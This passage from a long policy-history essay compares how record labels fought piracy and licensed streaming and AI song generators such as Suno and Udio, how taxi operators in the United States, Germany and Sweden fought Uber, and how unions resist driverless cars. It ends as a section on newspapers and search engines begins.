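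In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent that winter, but the record companies' legal threats had given people a new reason to lie. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers on the network. They found that sharing fell after the threats and that heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones, but plenty of music remained available. Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues (2004) measured traffic on internet backbone links and found no decline in file-sharing, which newer programs had made harder to detect by disguising their traffic.

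Sweden provides a cleaner test. A law of April 2009 made it easier for copyright owners to identify file-sharers. Adermon and Liang (2014) estimated that it cut internet traffic by 16 percent and raised music sales by 36 percent in its first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because few cases followed. A credible threat can change behaviour for a while. But the American suits reached about 35,000 of tens of millions of file-sharers, and they did little to help the labels negotiate with any company.

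### The fall in revenue, and piracy's share of it

The RIAA's American figures count retail value, while the IFPI's world figures count what record companies receive, so the two are not directly comparable. Tianshi (2026) gives the latest world total and counts 2025 as the eleventh consecutive year of growth.

| Revenue | 1999 | 2014 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, at the time | $14.6bn | $6.7bn | $17.7bn (2024) |
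| United States, in 2024 dollars | about $27bn | about $9bn | $17.7bn |
| World, at the time | about $22bn | about $13bn | $31.7bn (2025) |
| World, in 2025 dollars | about $43bn | about $18bn | $31.7bn |

After inflation, American revenue in 2024 was still about a third below its peak, and world revenue in 2025 about a quarter below.

Economists disagree about how much of the fall in record sales to blame on piracy. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) compared downloads with album sales in late 2002 and found an effect close to zero. Popular albums are both bought and downloaded more, so they isolated the effect of downloading by using German school holidays, when more German teenagers were online and American users had more files to choose from. Seung-Hyun Hong (2013) compared the spending of households with and without internet access and attributed about 20 percent of the fall in the Napster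 years to file-sharing, mostly in homes with children aged 6 to 17. Stan Liebowitz (2016), who has repeatedly disputed the finding of no effect, converted the published estimates to a common scale and concluded that piracy could explain the whole decline.

Most studies find that piracy hurt record sales, but its share of the decline is hard to determine because other changes came at the same time. Someone who wanted two songs from a $14 CD could buy them from Apple for $1.98, 86 percent less, without any piracy. Fans had also finished replacing their old vinyl records with CDs.

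### What the right to refuse was worth

The Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act of 1995 gave the labels a stronger position in streaming than they had in downloads to computers. Peters explains that Congress had never required American radio stations to pay for playing recordings, because it thought airplay promoted sales. Digital transmission seemed likely to replace sales, so the act gave recordings a new right, which varied by type of service.

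| Service | Could a label refuse? | Payment for recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AM and FM radio | No | None required |
| Internet radio, where the listener can't pick songs | No, if the service meets the legal conditions | Rate set by government-appointed judges, or by agreement |
| On-demand streaming, such as Spotify | Yes | Whatever the parties agree |

Spotify, which launched in 2008, needed every major label's consent. The majors and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, together received about 18 percent of the company for a token price. After Spotify listed its shares in 2018, Warner sold its stake for about $500m, and Sony sold half of its stake for about $750m.

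The labels also made Spotify carry much of the risk. In its 2011 American contract with Sony, which The Verge published in 2015, Spotify agreed to pay up to $42.5m in advances over three years. For paying subscribers, Sony received its share of streams multiplied by the higher of 60 percent of Spotify's revenue and $6 a subscriber. If Sony had 25 percent of streams and Spotify cut its price from $10 to $5, Sony would still receive $1.50 per subscriber, compared with $0.75 under the percentage alone. Another clause entitled Sony to match better terms that Spotify gave a rival label.

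Music publishers, who own the songs rather than the recordings, supplied the same services as the labels at the same time. But publishers could not refuse to license copies, because of the compulsory licence that record companies had won in 1909. In the United States, labels have received about half of streaming revenue or more, and publishers about 15 percent. Labels spend more on making and promoting records, which would justify some difference. But when a film uses a song, the label and the publisher are both free to refuse, and they commonly receive equal fees.

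### The Music Modernization Act and Article 17

The compulsory licence also caused problems for streaming services, which had to license songs one at a time and often could not find the owner. Wixen, a music publisher, sued Spotify for $1.6bn in December 2017. The Music Modernization Act of October 2018 replaced song-by-song licensing with a blanket licence covering every song. Since January 2021, a nonprofit collective funded by the services has issued the licence, collected royalties and found the owners. In its first weeks, the services gave it $424m in royalties that they had failed to match to owners. In exchange, they gained protection from large damages for past unlicensed use, unless the owner had sued before 2018.

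Publishers and songwriters gained a rate-setting standard closer to market prices. The labels won federal protection for recordings made before 1972, which had depended on differing state laws. No organised group in the talks came away worse off, so both chambers passed the bill without opposition. Litman's account of negotiated copyright laws would predict this outcome. It would also predict that radio stations, which objected to paying for recordings, would continue paying nothing for them.

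The labels also targeted the safe harbour for sites that host users' uploads. YouTube could carry unlicensed music until someone complained, so a label that refused its terms had to keep sending takedown notices. The IFPI estimated that in 2015 Spotify paid record companies about $20 per user and YouTube less than $1. Labels called the difference the "value gap".

They got a new rule in Europe. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large upload platforms directly liable for what users post unless they have licences. A platform without a licence escapes liability only if it:

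- made its best efforts to get permission,
- made its best efforts to keep out works that owners had identified,
- removed infringing uploads promptly after notice and tried to stop them from returning.

The directive sets lighter duties for young, small platforms and preserves users' right to quote and parody. The European Parliament refused to advance it in 2018, after a campaign by platforms and internet users. Parliament later passed it by 348 votes to 274. Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike out the filtering duties and lost in 2022.

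In the United States the labels got no such change, although the Copyright Office agreed in 2020 that the balance had tilted against copyright owners. It is hard to tell how much the labels gained in Europe, because YouTube already had licences and a system for recognising music. The directive also lets companies copy works for data analysis unless the owner opts out. This exception attracted far less attention than Article 17, and AI developers have since relied on it.

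### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate finished songs from a written description. By 2024 mergers had reduced the five majors to Universal, Sony and Warner. That June the three sued Suno and Udio for copying recordings to train their models, two months after Udio launched. Suno conceded that it had used tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" the labels' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Both companies say this was fair use.

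Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner did the same in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Warner also settled with Suno that month. The first licence came 16 months after the lawsuit. After suing Napster, the majors took 40 months to license Apple, and they never jointly licensed Napster's own file-sharing service.

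Warner's terms changed Suno's product as well as the price. Suno agreed to retire its existing models and build new ones with licensed music. It released the new models, called v6, on 9 September 2026, and had by then also capped how many songs subscribers can download. Suno's product chief said that the training data excludes Universal's and Sony's music (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). The two companies dispute this, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to use unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

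Independent companies also used refusal as a bargaining tool. In April 2026 the French distributor Believe stopped distributing songs made with Suno, and it resumed in September when it signed a licence that lets artists choose whether to take part, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Universal chose a different partner that month, announcing a platform with the voice company ElevenLabs for remixing songs by participating artists (Universal Music Group 2026).

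Music publishers face no compulsory licence for AI training, and their terms have improved. Their American trade association signed a deal with Udio in June 2026 that the association's president called the first to value songs and recordings equally in AI training. This fits the view that publishers' share of streaming revenue was low more because of their weaker legal right than because songs were worth less than recordings.

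Sony is still suing Udio, and Sony and Universal are suing Suno. Once the labels could inspect the training data, they used audio-matching software to find their recordings in it. The Suno case began with 560 recordings, and the labels asked to add 61,026. Judges in both cases refused such additions because they would cause delay, so the labels filed new suits. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the second Suno suit, filed in September, covers 60,202 recordings.

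American law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 60,202 recordings, damages could range from about $45m to about $9bn. Suno raised money this year at a valuation of $5.4bn, so the maximum could destroy the company, though the minimum would not. A settlement is worth more to Suno the less sure it is of how much a jury would award.

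The outcome depends mainly on whether the training was fair use. Suno cites two 2025 rulings that found AI training on books transformative, meaning it put the works to a new purpose. The labels answer that a song generator's output competes directly with the recordings that trained it, and that a flood of machine-made songs can dilute the market for human ones even if none copies a particular recording. They cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up over half of its daily uploads in July 2026. This argument is stronger for music than for a chatbot trained on novels, but American courts have not yet ruled on it for song generators.

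The labels are also relying again on the 1998 ban on breaking digital locks. Suno and Udio admit taking audio from YouTube, and the labels say the companies defeated its "rolling cipher", a changing code that blocks download programs. Two judges have let the claim proceed. It depends on whether the cipher is an access control, which nobody may break, or a copy control, which a user may break. Anyone can watch a YouTube video free, so Suno can argue that the cipher restricts only copying. Suno also says the labels have no standing to sue over YouTube's lock. If the labels win this claim, they can collect up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the training was fair use.

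In Germany, songwriters won a ruling on 31 July 2026, when a Munich court held that Suno's training in the United States and its output in Germany both infringed copyright. GEMA, which brought the case, describes it in *Court rules in favour of music creators* as its second victory over an AI company. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) cautions that the judgment is not final. In November a federal judge in the United States dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic had copied the words of more than 20,000 songs, though Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend them and try again.

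Performers are less sure than the labels that the new deals are good for performers. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money in June 2026. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, has told staff that artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers.

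The labels also backed legislation early, including a Tennessee law of March 2024 that was the first in the United States to protect a person's voice from unauthorised AI imitation. Both the RIAA and YouTube supported the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill with a similar aim, when its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025.

### Whether the lawsuits helped

Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) presents the Suno and Udio settlements as proof of the labels' legal leverage. Evidence from streaming supports this. Labels got the best terms where they could refuse to license their music, a court-set or negotiated rate where they usually couldn't, and nothing from AM and FM radio. Congress created the right to refuse, but it would have been worth little if companies could have ignored it without consequence. The Napster case showed investors that an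 unlicensed service could lose everything, and Spotify got its licences before it launched.

The industry's losses between 2001 and 2003 came more from its refusal to license than from its lawsuits. The labels could have sued Napster and still sold songs that customers could keep and put on a portable player, but they let Apple do that on its own terms. Peters similarly warns that badly used legal tactics harm everyone by delaying new technology. The suits against individuals are the hardest to defend, because file-sharers could not offer a licence fee and had no service to change.

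Experience may partly explain why the record companies licensed faster with AI, but the circumstances also differ. Unlike Napster, Suno has subscribers and investors' money to pay the labels with. It also has a plausible defence, so both sides risked losing in court. A song generator can omit one major's catalogue, as v6 is meant to, whereas a download store without Universal would have disappointed customers daily. That makes it easier for one label to settle alone, and Warner has not repeated Bertelsmann's experience.

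Lawsuits can also weaken the labels' bargaining power. In 2019 labels won a $1bn verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers shared music, but an appeals court threw out the damages. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox and narrowed internet providers' contributory liability, a doctrine that had helped to bring down Napster. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists the decision among the year's most important.

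Sony and Universal are taking a similar risk with Suno. If the court finds that training is fair use, AI companies will have less reason to pay for recordings, and Warner will have been wise to sign first. If the labels win, Sony and Universal can charge more than Warner did. Suno has asked the judge to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (PayAuthors, 2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for the motions that would let him make that ruling.

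## 2009 to 2026: Taxi operators against Uber in the United States, Germany and Sweden

Record companies could bargain with Spotify because it needed their recordings, but Uber needed nothing that taxi operators owned. The operators depended on licensing rules, which protected them only if enforced.

Local governments in Germany and most large American cities limited the number of taxis, set their fares, and checked vehicles, drivers and insurance. According to the National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), such rules grew over decades as officials responded to abuses, while smaller cities regulated taxis more like restaurants. New York and several other cities enforced the limit through medallions, permits that owners could sell or lease. New York fixed the number in 1937 and still had only about 13,500 yellow cabs in 2018. Stigler expected industries to prefer entry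 limits like these to cash subsidies.

Limousines and car services also had licensed drivers, but they could carry only passengers who booked in advance, whereas taxis could stop for anyone who hailed them. The two trades barely competed when booking meant a telephone call and a wait, but smartphone apps made booking almost as quick as hailing a taxi.

### Uber starts before it has permission

Uber, founded in 2009, opened in San Francisco in June 2010 with licensed limousine drivers. That autumn, city and state officials ordered it to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2012 two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, began connecting passengers with ordinary people driving their own cars, and Uber soon opened its cheap service, UberX, to such drivers.

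In California, cities regulate taxis, but a state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates limousines. Its enforcement staff sent all three companies cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations for operating without authority. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) records that the staff settled in 2013 and let the companies operate while the agency wrote new rules, so they kept gaining users during the rulemaking. Veena Dubal, a law professor, argues in *Rule-Making as Structural Violence* that the officials' refusal to enforce existing taxi law restructured the trade around the world.

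Uber told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that it had no jurisdiction. The company argued, among other things, that federal policy barred the regulation of information services provided over the internet, the category that had shielded broadband companies from common-carrier duties. Taxi companies wanted the existing rules to apply to everyone. Luxor Cab, for instance, argued that a new way of summoning a car did not change the business. Taxi operators took part in the talks, and their state association helped write the official report of the agency's workshop.

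In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) created a new category, the transportation network company, for any company that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers using their personal vehicles for prearranged, paid trips. The company, rather than the driver, holds the permit. It must check drivers' criminal records, train them, insure the trips and ban drugs and alcohol. The CPUC (2013) announcement also lists a 19-point car inspection. The rules set no fares and no limit on the number of cars. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, had objected in its *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013) that the state was leaving the companies to enforce critical safety rules on themselves.

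Uber lost its opening demand, which was to have no regulator at all. But by July, Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) was welcoming the California Public Utilities Commission's draft decision, which freed the company from both the cap on taxi numbers and oversight by the cities that enforced it. The taxi operators had asked for equal rules, but the commission proposed separate, lighter ones for their competitors.

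### Two sets of rules

Other states followed California. By August 2016, 34 had passed laws on ride-hailing, according to Collier, Dubal and Carter's *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), and *A World Tour of For-Hire and TNC Regulation*, in the trade magazine Chauffeur Driven, counted 48 by June 2017. Collier, Dubal and Carter described the pattern in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018) and called it "challenger capture". A newcomer "successfully disregarded" the old rules, which stayed on the books, and legislators then wrote separate rules for it, largely on terms it found acceptable. This reverses the usual story, in which the established industry captures its regulator.

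For taxi operators, this was in some ways worse than deregulation. If cities had repealed the old rules, taxis could have cut their fares on quiet nights or raised them on busy ones. Instead, they kept their fixed fares and costly permits while competing with cars that had neither.

Amit Tzur's *Uber Über regulation?* (2019) examines the 40 largest American cities. Regulators in 31 of them (77.5 percent) approved the new ride-hailing services, and they rarely took harsh action even when the companies were operating illegally. Cities where taxi interests were already organised were somewhat less accepting, so lobbying had some effect. Tzur uses the theory of collective action to explain the approvals. Passengers are a latent group in Olson's sense, but Uber organised them itself because it stood to collect much of the benefit and could reach every one of them through the app.

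In some cities Uber won approval but lost on the terms. In December 2015 Austin's council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft gathered signatures to force a public vote on a looser rule and spent more than $8m on the campaign. In May 2016 voters rejected the looser rule by 56 percent to 44, and both companies left the city two days later. Uber also threatened to leave Houston, which has about twice Austin's population, but stayed.

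Uber and Lyft then took the dispute to the Texas legislature. A state law signed in May 2017 overturned the Austin voters' decision after a year, replacing the cities' rules with a state permit and background checks that the companies run themselves. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin at once. The NELP's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by an advocacy group for low-paid workers, describes this kind of state preemption as a strategy pioneered by the tobacco industry and the National Rifle Association. The group opposes Uber, but Texas fits its account. AI developers have since asked Congress to preempt state laws.

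### New York's cap

Uber could enter New York legally because the city capped the number of taxis but not for-hire cars, and did not regulate for-hire fares. According to *The politics of Uber* (Valdez 2023), a comparison of New York, Madrid and Berlin, Uber arrived in 2011 with licensed drivers, and by 2015 it accounted for 20,000 of the 25,000 cars added to the for-hire trade. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap that year, Uber added a "De Blasio" tab to its app that showed how long users would wait for a car if the cap passed. The council dropped the plan.

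By July 2017 Uber carried more passengers than New York's yellow cabs, with 289,000 trips a day against 277,000. By February 2018 the city had 100,000 for-hire vehicles, about two-thirds of them affiliated with Uber. That August the council stopped issuing most new for-hire licences for a year, and the city later extended the restriction. The city also set a minimum rate of about $17 an hour for drivers, which raised their average pay by 22.5 percent.

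Uber lost in 2018 even though it had grown much larger since 2015. Valdez argues that the city shifted the debate from passengers' waiting times to the drivers, several of whom had killed themselves that year, some of them deep in debt. Uber could mobilise its passengers against a cap but could not easily claim to speak for drivers whose pay it was cutting.

Taxi owners thus won the cap they had wanted, but by then there were more than seven for-hire cars on the road for every cab. The cap also gave holders of existing for-hire licences the same protection from newcomers that medallion owners had received in 1937.

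### Germany: into court within months

German cities limited taxi numbers too, and a federal law required anyone carrying passengers for money to hold a permit. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen traces Uber's arrival in *Regulating Uber* (2018). The company began in Berlin in 2013 with a limousine service, which caused little trouble. In April 2014 it added UberPop, in which people without a commercial licence drove their own cars. Local taxi companies sued immediately. Uber launched in Hamburg in July, and within days officials ordered it to stop.

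Taxi Deutschland, a national cooperative of taxi companies with its own app, then asked a Frankfurt court to ban the service nationwide. It relied on the law against unfair competition, which let one business sue another for gaining an advantage by breaking the rules. The court granted an urgent injunction in late August 2014 but lifted it in September because it no longer considered the matter urgent. On 18 March 2015, ruling on the main case, it prohibited Uber from using drivers without permits anywhere in Germany. Taxi companies had meanwhile run sting operations to catch UberPop drivers, who risked large fines.

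Speed mattered because more drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted passengers, who attracted more drivers. The lawsuits frightened drivers off before this cycle could start. Even in Munich passengers waited a long time for a car, so few people would have missed the service. In London, by contrast, Uber had been growing for five years when the city refused to renew its licence in 2017. A petition against the decision gathered 500,000 signatures within hours, and Uber still operates there.

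The operators also chose their allies well. They presented themselves as part of the public transport network, and both the conservative transport minister and the Social Democratic labour minister criticised Uber. However, the head of Germany's competition authority welcomed the company, and a government advisory board warned against defending outdated business models. Restricting Uber cost passengers money, since UberX, which returned to Berlin in 2016 with licensed drivers, charged about 20 percent less than a taxi.

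UberX had to use rental cars with drivers, which by law must return to their base after each trip before taking another. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, called the requirement "senseless" in 2018, but parliament kept it when it reformed the law in 2021. The taxi operators did very well on two of the tests of influence, because the main rule matched their demand and has outlasted its American equivalents. They did less well in the market, where Uber grew through rental-car firms, many of which ignored the duty to return to base. Berlin's taxi fleet shrank from about 8,000 cars to fewer than 6,000 by 2024.

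### Sweden: an argument about tax

Sweden had abolished limits on taxi numbers and controls on fares in July 1990. Its best-known taxi brands own no cars but license their name and booking system to small firms, which pay a monthly fee and a share of each fare. A senior official told Thelen that, from the government's point of view, Uber was "just another operator". The marketing head of Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed it as an incentive to improve technology. Many licensed drivers switched to Uber because it took about 20 percent of each fare instead of 35 and charged no monthly fee.

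The trouble in Sweden came from the taximeter, which the law required in every taxi. Tax inspectors used its records to check drivers' earnings. Uber's app calculated the fare separately and passed the money through the Netherlands, where Swedish inspectors could not see it. Drivers typically set the meter to the minimum fare of 90 kronor, whatever the length of the trip. On a 300-kronor trip, the driver would receive 240 kronor after Uber's cut, but the meter would record only 90.

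Undercover checks exposed the practice, and courts convicted 21 UberPop drivers. Taxi firms complained that tax evasion was subsidising their competitor. Unions joined them, because taxes rather than employers' contributions fund most Swedish benefits. Centre-right and centre-left politicians agreed that newcomers must pay tax like everyone else.

Uber ended UberPop in Sweden in May 2016, and its licensed service continued. A government commission proposed letting app-based taxis replace the meter with other equipment that would report fares to the authorities, and a new category for such taxis took effect in 2021. Uber accepted licensed drivers and tax reporting, and the state stopped requiring these taxis to carry a meter they no longer used. Swedish taxi firms won the equal treatment that American operators had sought in vain, partly because the Swedish firms were not also asking for a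 limit on the number of cars.

### Why the three countries differed

Thelen argues that Uber caused a different problem in each country, depending on the country's institutions. The problem determined which groups joined the fight, and their alliances determined the rules. American taxi operators faced an alliance between Uber and its passengers. German operators allied with transport authorities and spoke for passengers who wanted reliable service. Swedish operators allied with unions and tax inspectors, who appealed to the public as taxpayers.

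She supports this with interviews and with 631 newspaper articles on disputes over Uber, published up to June 2016.

| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rules before Uber | Caps and set fares in most large cities | Caps and set fares | Neither, since 1990 |
| Main dispute | Consumer choice | Unfair competition | Tax |
| Where it was settled | City councils and state legislatures | Courts | National government |
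| Articles mentioning the taxi industry | 23% | 58% | 20% |
| Unlicensed drivers | Legal in a new category | Banned in 2015 | Ended in 2016 |

The counts show what newspapers reported, which may differ from what moved officials, but they fit the case histories.

Thelen rejects several simpler explanations because each fails to fit some of the cases. Strict taxi rules cannot be the whole answer, since Germany and the United States both had them and Uber fared differently in each. Good public transport might make Uber less necessary, but Sweden and New York have it and Uber grew in both. Proportional electoral systems might favour producers over consumers, but Germany and Sweden both use one and their outcomes also differed. Party politics explains little, because the main parties largely agreed in all three countries. These comparisons show that no single factor accounts for every case, but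 they don't show that any factor was unimportant, and three countries are too few to separate the effects of several factors at once.

Valdez revives the first of these explanations by looking at a different set of rules, those for cars for hire. She argues that Uber's success depended on how strictly a city regulated these cars, because they were its legal way in. New York had no cap on them, Madrid allowed one for every 30 taxis, and Berlin had its return-to-base rule. Uber did best in New York and worst in Berlin, with Madrid in between. In cities where it could grow, it became part of daily life for passengers and drivers, which gave it power over the next round of rules. Elsewhere it obeyed the law as far as it had to and kept lobbying.

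Her account works well for the three cities but poorly for San Francisco. Unlicensed drivers were illegal there too, but officials let them continue. The law itself mattered less than whether anyone would enforce it quickly, and in Germany the taxi operators could enforce it themselves. American operators also sued, but on weaker legal grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that a Chicago medallion gave its owner a right to run a taxi but not to be free of competition. In Boston, a judge rejected a claim of unfair competition in 2019, partly because the city had declined to enforce its taxi rules against Uber.

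German operators also benefited from national associations, which meant they needed to win only once. Taxi companies in San Francisco or Austin were often powerful locally, but while they fought Uber, it could grow in the next city and then cite that city as an example. Early obstruction succeeded in Germany because the law already favored the operators and they could enforce it nationwide. An industry cannot create those conditions in the few months after a rival appears.

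### Medallions, debt and compensation

Thelen reports that a New York medallion cost about $1.3m in 2014 and around $250,000 two years later. Owners blamed Uber, but medallions were already overpriced before Uber took many passengers. A 2019 New York Times investigation found that medallion prices rose from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1m in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders offered loans with little or no money down, and many borrowers paid only the interest.

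If a medallion adds $20,000 a year to its owner's income, a buyer who wants a 10 percent return will pay $200,000 for it. A buyer who can borrow the whole price at 4 percent, and never has to repay the principal, can afford $500,000, because the interest is then $20,000 a year. If that buyer also expects to resell at a profit, the price can go higher without any increase in the cab's earnings. The city had promoted medallions and earned hundreds of millions of dollars from selling them and taxing their resale. In 2020 the state's attorney general accused it of misleading buyers and demanded $810m.

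By 2016 the price had fallen almost to its 2002 level, not adjusted for inflation. Much of the fall from the peak was therefore the end of a bubble. Uber contributed by cutting the income that owners were using to repay loans they had taken out at the peak. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. The losses fell mainly on drivers who had bought late, many of them immigrants, while those who had sold near the peak kept their gains from the old limit on entry.

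Owners won some debt relief by bargaining after the damage was done. New York City first offered small grants in March 2021. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance responded with weeks of protest outside City Hall and a 15-day hunger strike. That November the city and the largest lender agreed to cut eligible loans to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of this and guarantee the remaining $170,000, which the owner would repay over 20 years at 5 percent, or $1,122 a month. A $550,000 debt, typical before the deal, would have cost about $3,630 a month on the same terms.

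Australian states compensated taxi licence owners when they legalised ride-hailing. New South Wales paid A$20,000 a licence from 2016, for up to two licences, and in 2022 added up to A$150,000 for each eligible Sydney licence. Victoria abolished its tradable licences, which had once sold for about A$500,000 in Melbourne, and paid owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of the next three. Both states recovered money through a levy of about A$1 on each trip, including Uber's. Owners and drivers also sued Uber for operating illegally before the law changed. In 2024 it agreed to pay A$271.8m, or roughly A$34,000 for each of the more than 8,000 people in the case before legal costs.

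These payments were substantial, but they compensated owners for a limit on competitors that had already gone. In both countries, owners mainly argued that the state had sold or approved their licences and then made them nearly worthless. This argument could win them money but could not restore the limit, because by then too many people were using the competitors' services.

### Uber writes its own labour rule

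According to *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, Uber resisted most regulation but fought hardest against rules that restricted the supply of drivers or gave them the rights of employees. In September 2019 California passed a law that made it much harder to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors, and in August 2020 a judge ordered them to comply. They threatened to suspend service in the state, but dropped the threat when an appeals court gave them more time.

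Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies had already written Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers from the new law and keep them as contractors. The companies spent about $200m on it, and 59 percent of voters approved it in November 2020. In return, the companies guaranteed drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage and 30 cents a mile, and contributed to health insurance for those who drove enough.

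The wage guarantee covers only the time between accepting a trip and completing it. In 2021, when the minimum wage was $14, a driver who spent 40 minutes of an hour on trips was guaranteed 1.2 × $14 × 40/60 = $11.20 for that hour. The mileage payment was about half the federal tax allowance for the cost of running a car. The measure preserved drivers' freedom to choose their hours, which many of them valued.

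The companies also made Proposition 22 hard to change by requiring a seven-eighths vote of the legislature to amend it. California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. Uber helped to draft it and paid for much of the campaign, although Valdez cites it as a regulation that Uber had to operate under. In 2025 the legislature gave drivers the right to form unions while remaining contractors, and Uber and Lyft accepted this in a deal that also cut the insurance the companies had to carry.

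### Driverless cars, with Uber among the incumbents

By June 2026 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was carrying passengers in ten American cities but not in New York. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits the taxi lobby, along with the mayor and the unions, with keeping it out. They had an easier task than against Uber in 2011, because state law required a human driver and Waymo waited for permission. Waymo's cars, with nobody at the wheel, could not have operated unnoticed as UberX drivers had. The company also had no passengers in New York to mobilise.

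Waymo tested eight cars in New York City, each with a person in the driver's seat, from August 2025 until its permit expired in March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026). In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless services elsewhere in the state. Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported on 19 February that she had withdrawn the plan. According to Daugherty (2026), writing in a transport union's newsletter, the New York Times attributed the withdrawal to her wish for union support on a separate plan to lower car insurance premiums. The insurance plan was also Uber's priority, and an Uber-backed group spent $12.7m lobbying on it in the first half of 2026, more than any other interest in the state, according to Jefferson's *Uber and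 Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026).

Unions led the opposition in most other states. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reported in May that labour groups had blocked proposals in at least eight states that year. The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, helped to defeat bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters backed a bill to require a human operator in every car. After talks with labour leaders, including those of a new union for 70,000 app drivers, the state's governor dropped a provision that would have let Waymo operate, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026).

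These groups have so far had more success stopping bills than passing their own. Minneapolis considered requiring paid "safety monitors" in driverless cars (Rogelberg 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The council passed an ordinance on driverless services, but the mayor vetoed it (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*).

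Uber is now one of the incumbents. It sold its own self-driving unit in 2020, and a passenger who books through Waymo's app pays Uber nothing. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes Uber's campaign for laws that would make every driverless operator also run human-driven cars. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that people drive at least 85 percent of an operator's rides during a three-year pilot. Such a rule would suit Uber, which already has drivers, and force Waymo to recruit them or work through a company that has them. Uber has put more than $10bn into driverless vehicles and the companies that make them, so its alliance with the unions may not last, and the president of one New York union told the Financial Times that he was not counting on it.

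In July 2026, by contrast, federal regulators let Zoox, owned by Amazon, charge for rides in up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years (Funk 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Zoox still needs state and local approval, which is the unions' main source of leverage.

Some legislators are trying to trade that leverage for concessions. In Illinois, where unions have just won drivers the right to organise, a bill for a limited pilot of driverless cars was still in committee in November. Waymo has had human drivers mapping Chicago's streets since February, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). A bill in Washington, D.C., would go further. The version described in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) would admit driverless cars, limit each operator to 200 of them, and give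 ride-hailing drivers and some maintenance workers collective bargaining rights. The drivers' groups have this offer because Waymo is still waiting to start service, whereas Uber was already operating in 2013, when American taxi owners got no comparable offer.

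## 2009 to 2026: Newspapers seek payment from search engines, social networks and AI companies

Newspapers adopted the web themselves, whereas taxi operators tried to keep a new service off the streets. Many American papers put their articles online for free in the mid-1990s. The New York Times opened its website in January 1996 and left most of it free until 2011. In 1995 nine large newspaper companies formed New Century Network, a joint venture to link their sites and sell advertising on them, and they closed it in 1998.

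Publishers therefore adopted the technology quickly but were slow to seek rules for it. In the 1990s their lobbyists were still guarding against the telephone companies. In 2002 Google launched Google News, which shows headlines and short excerpts from many sites and links to the full articles. Belgian publishers sued over it in 2006 and won. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) recounts that they then asked Google to link to them again, and that Google agreed in December 2012 on condition that they stopped suing. The Belgian publishers had won a right to forbid links, but they wanted to be paid for them. In 2009 large German publishers, with Axel Springer prominent among them, began campaigning for a new right that would bring in money.

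### Where the advertising went

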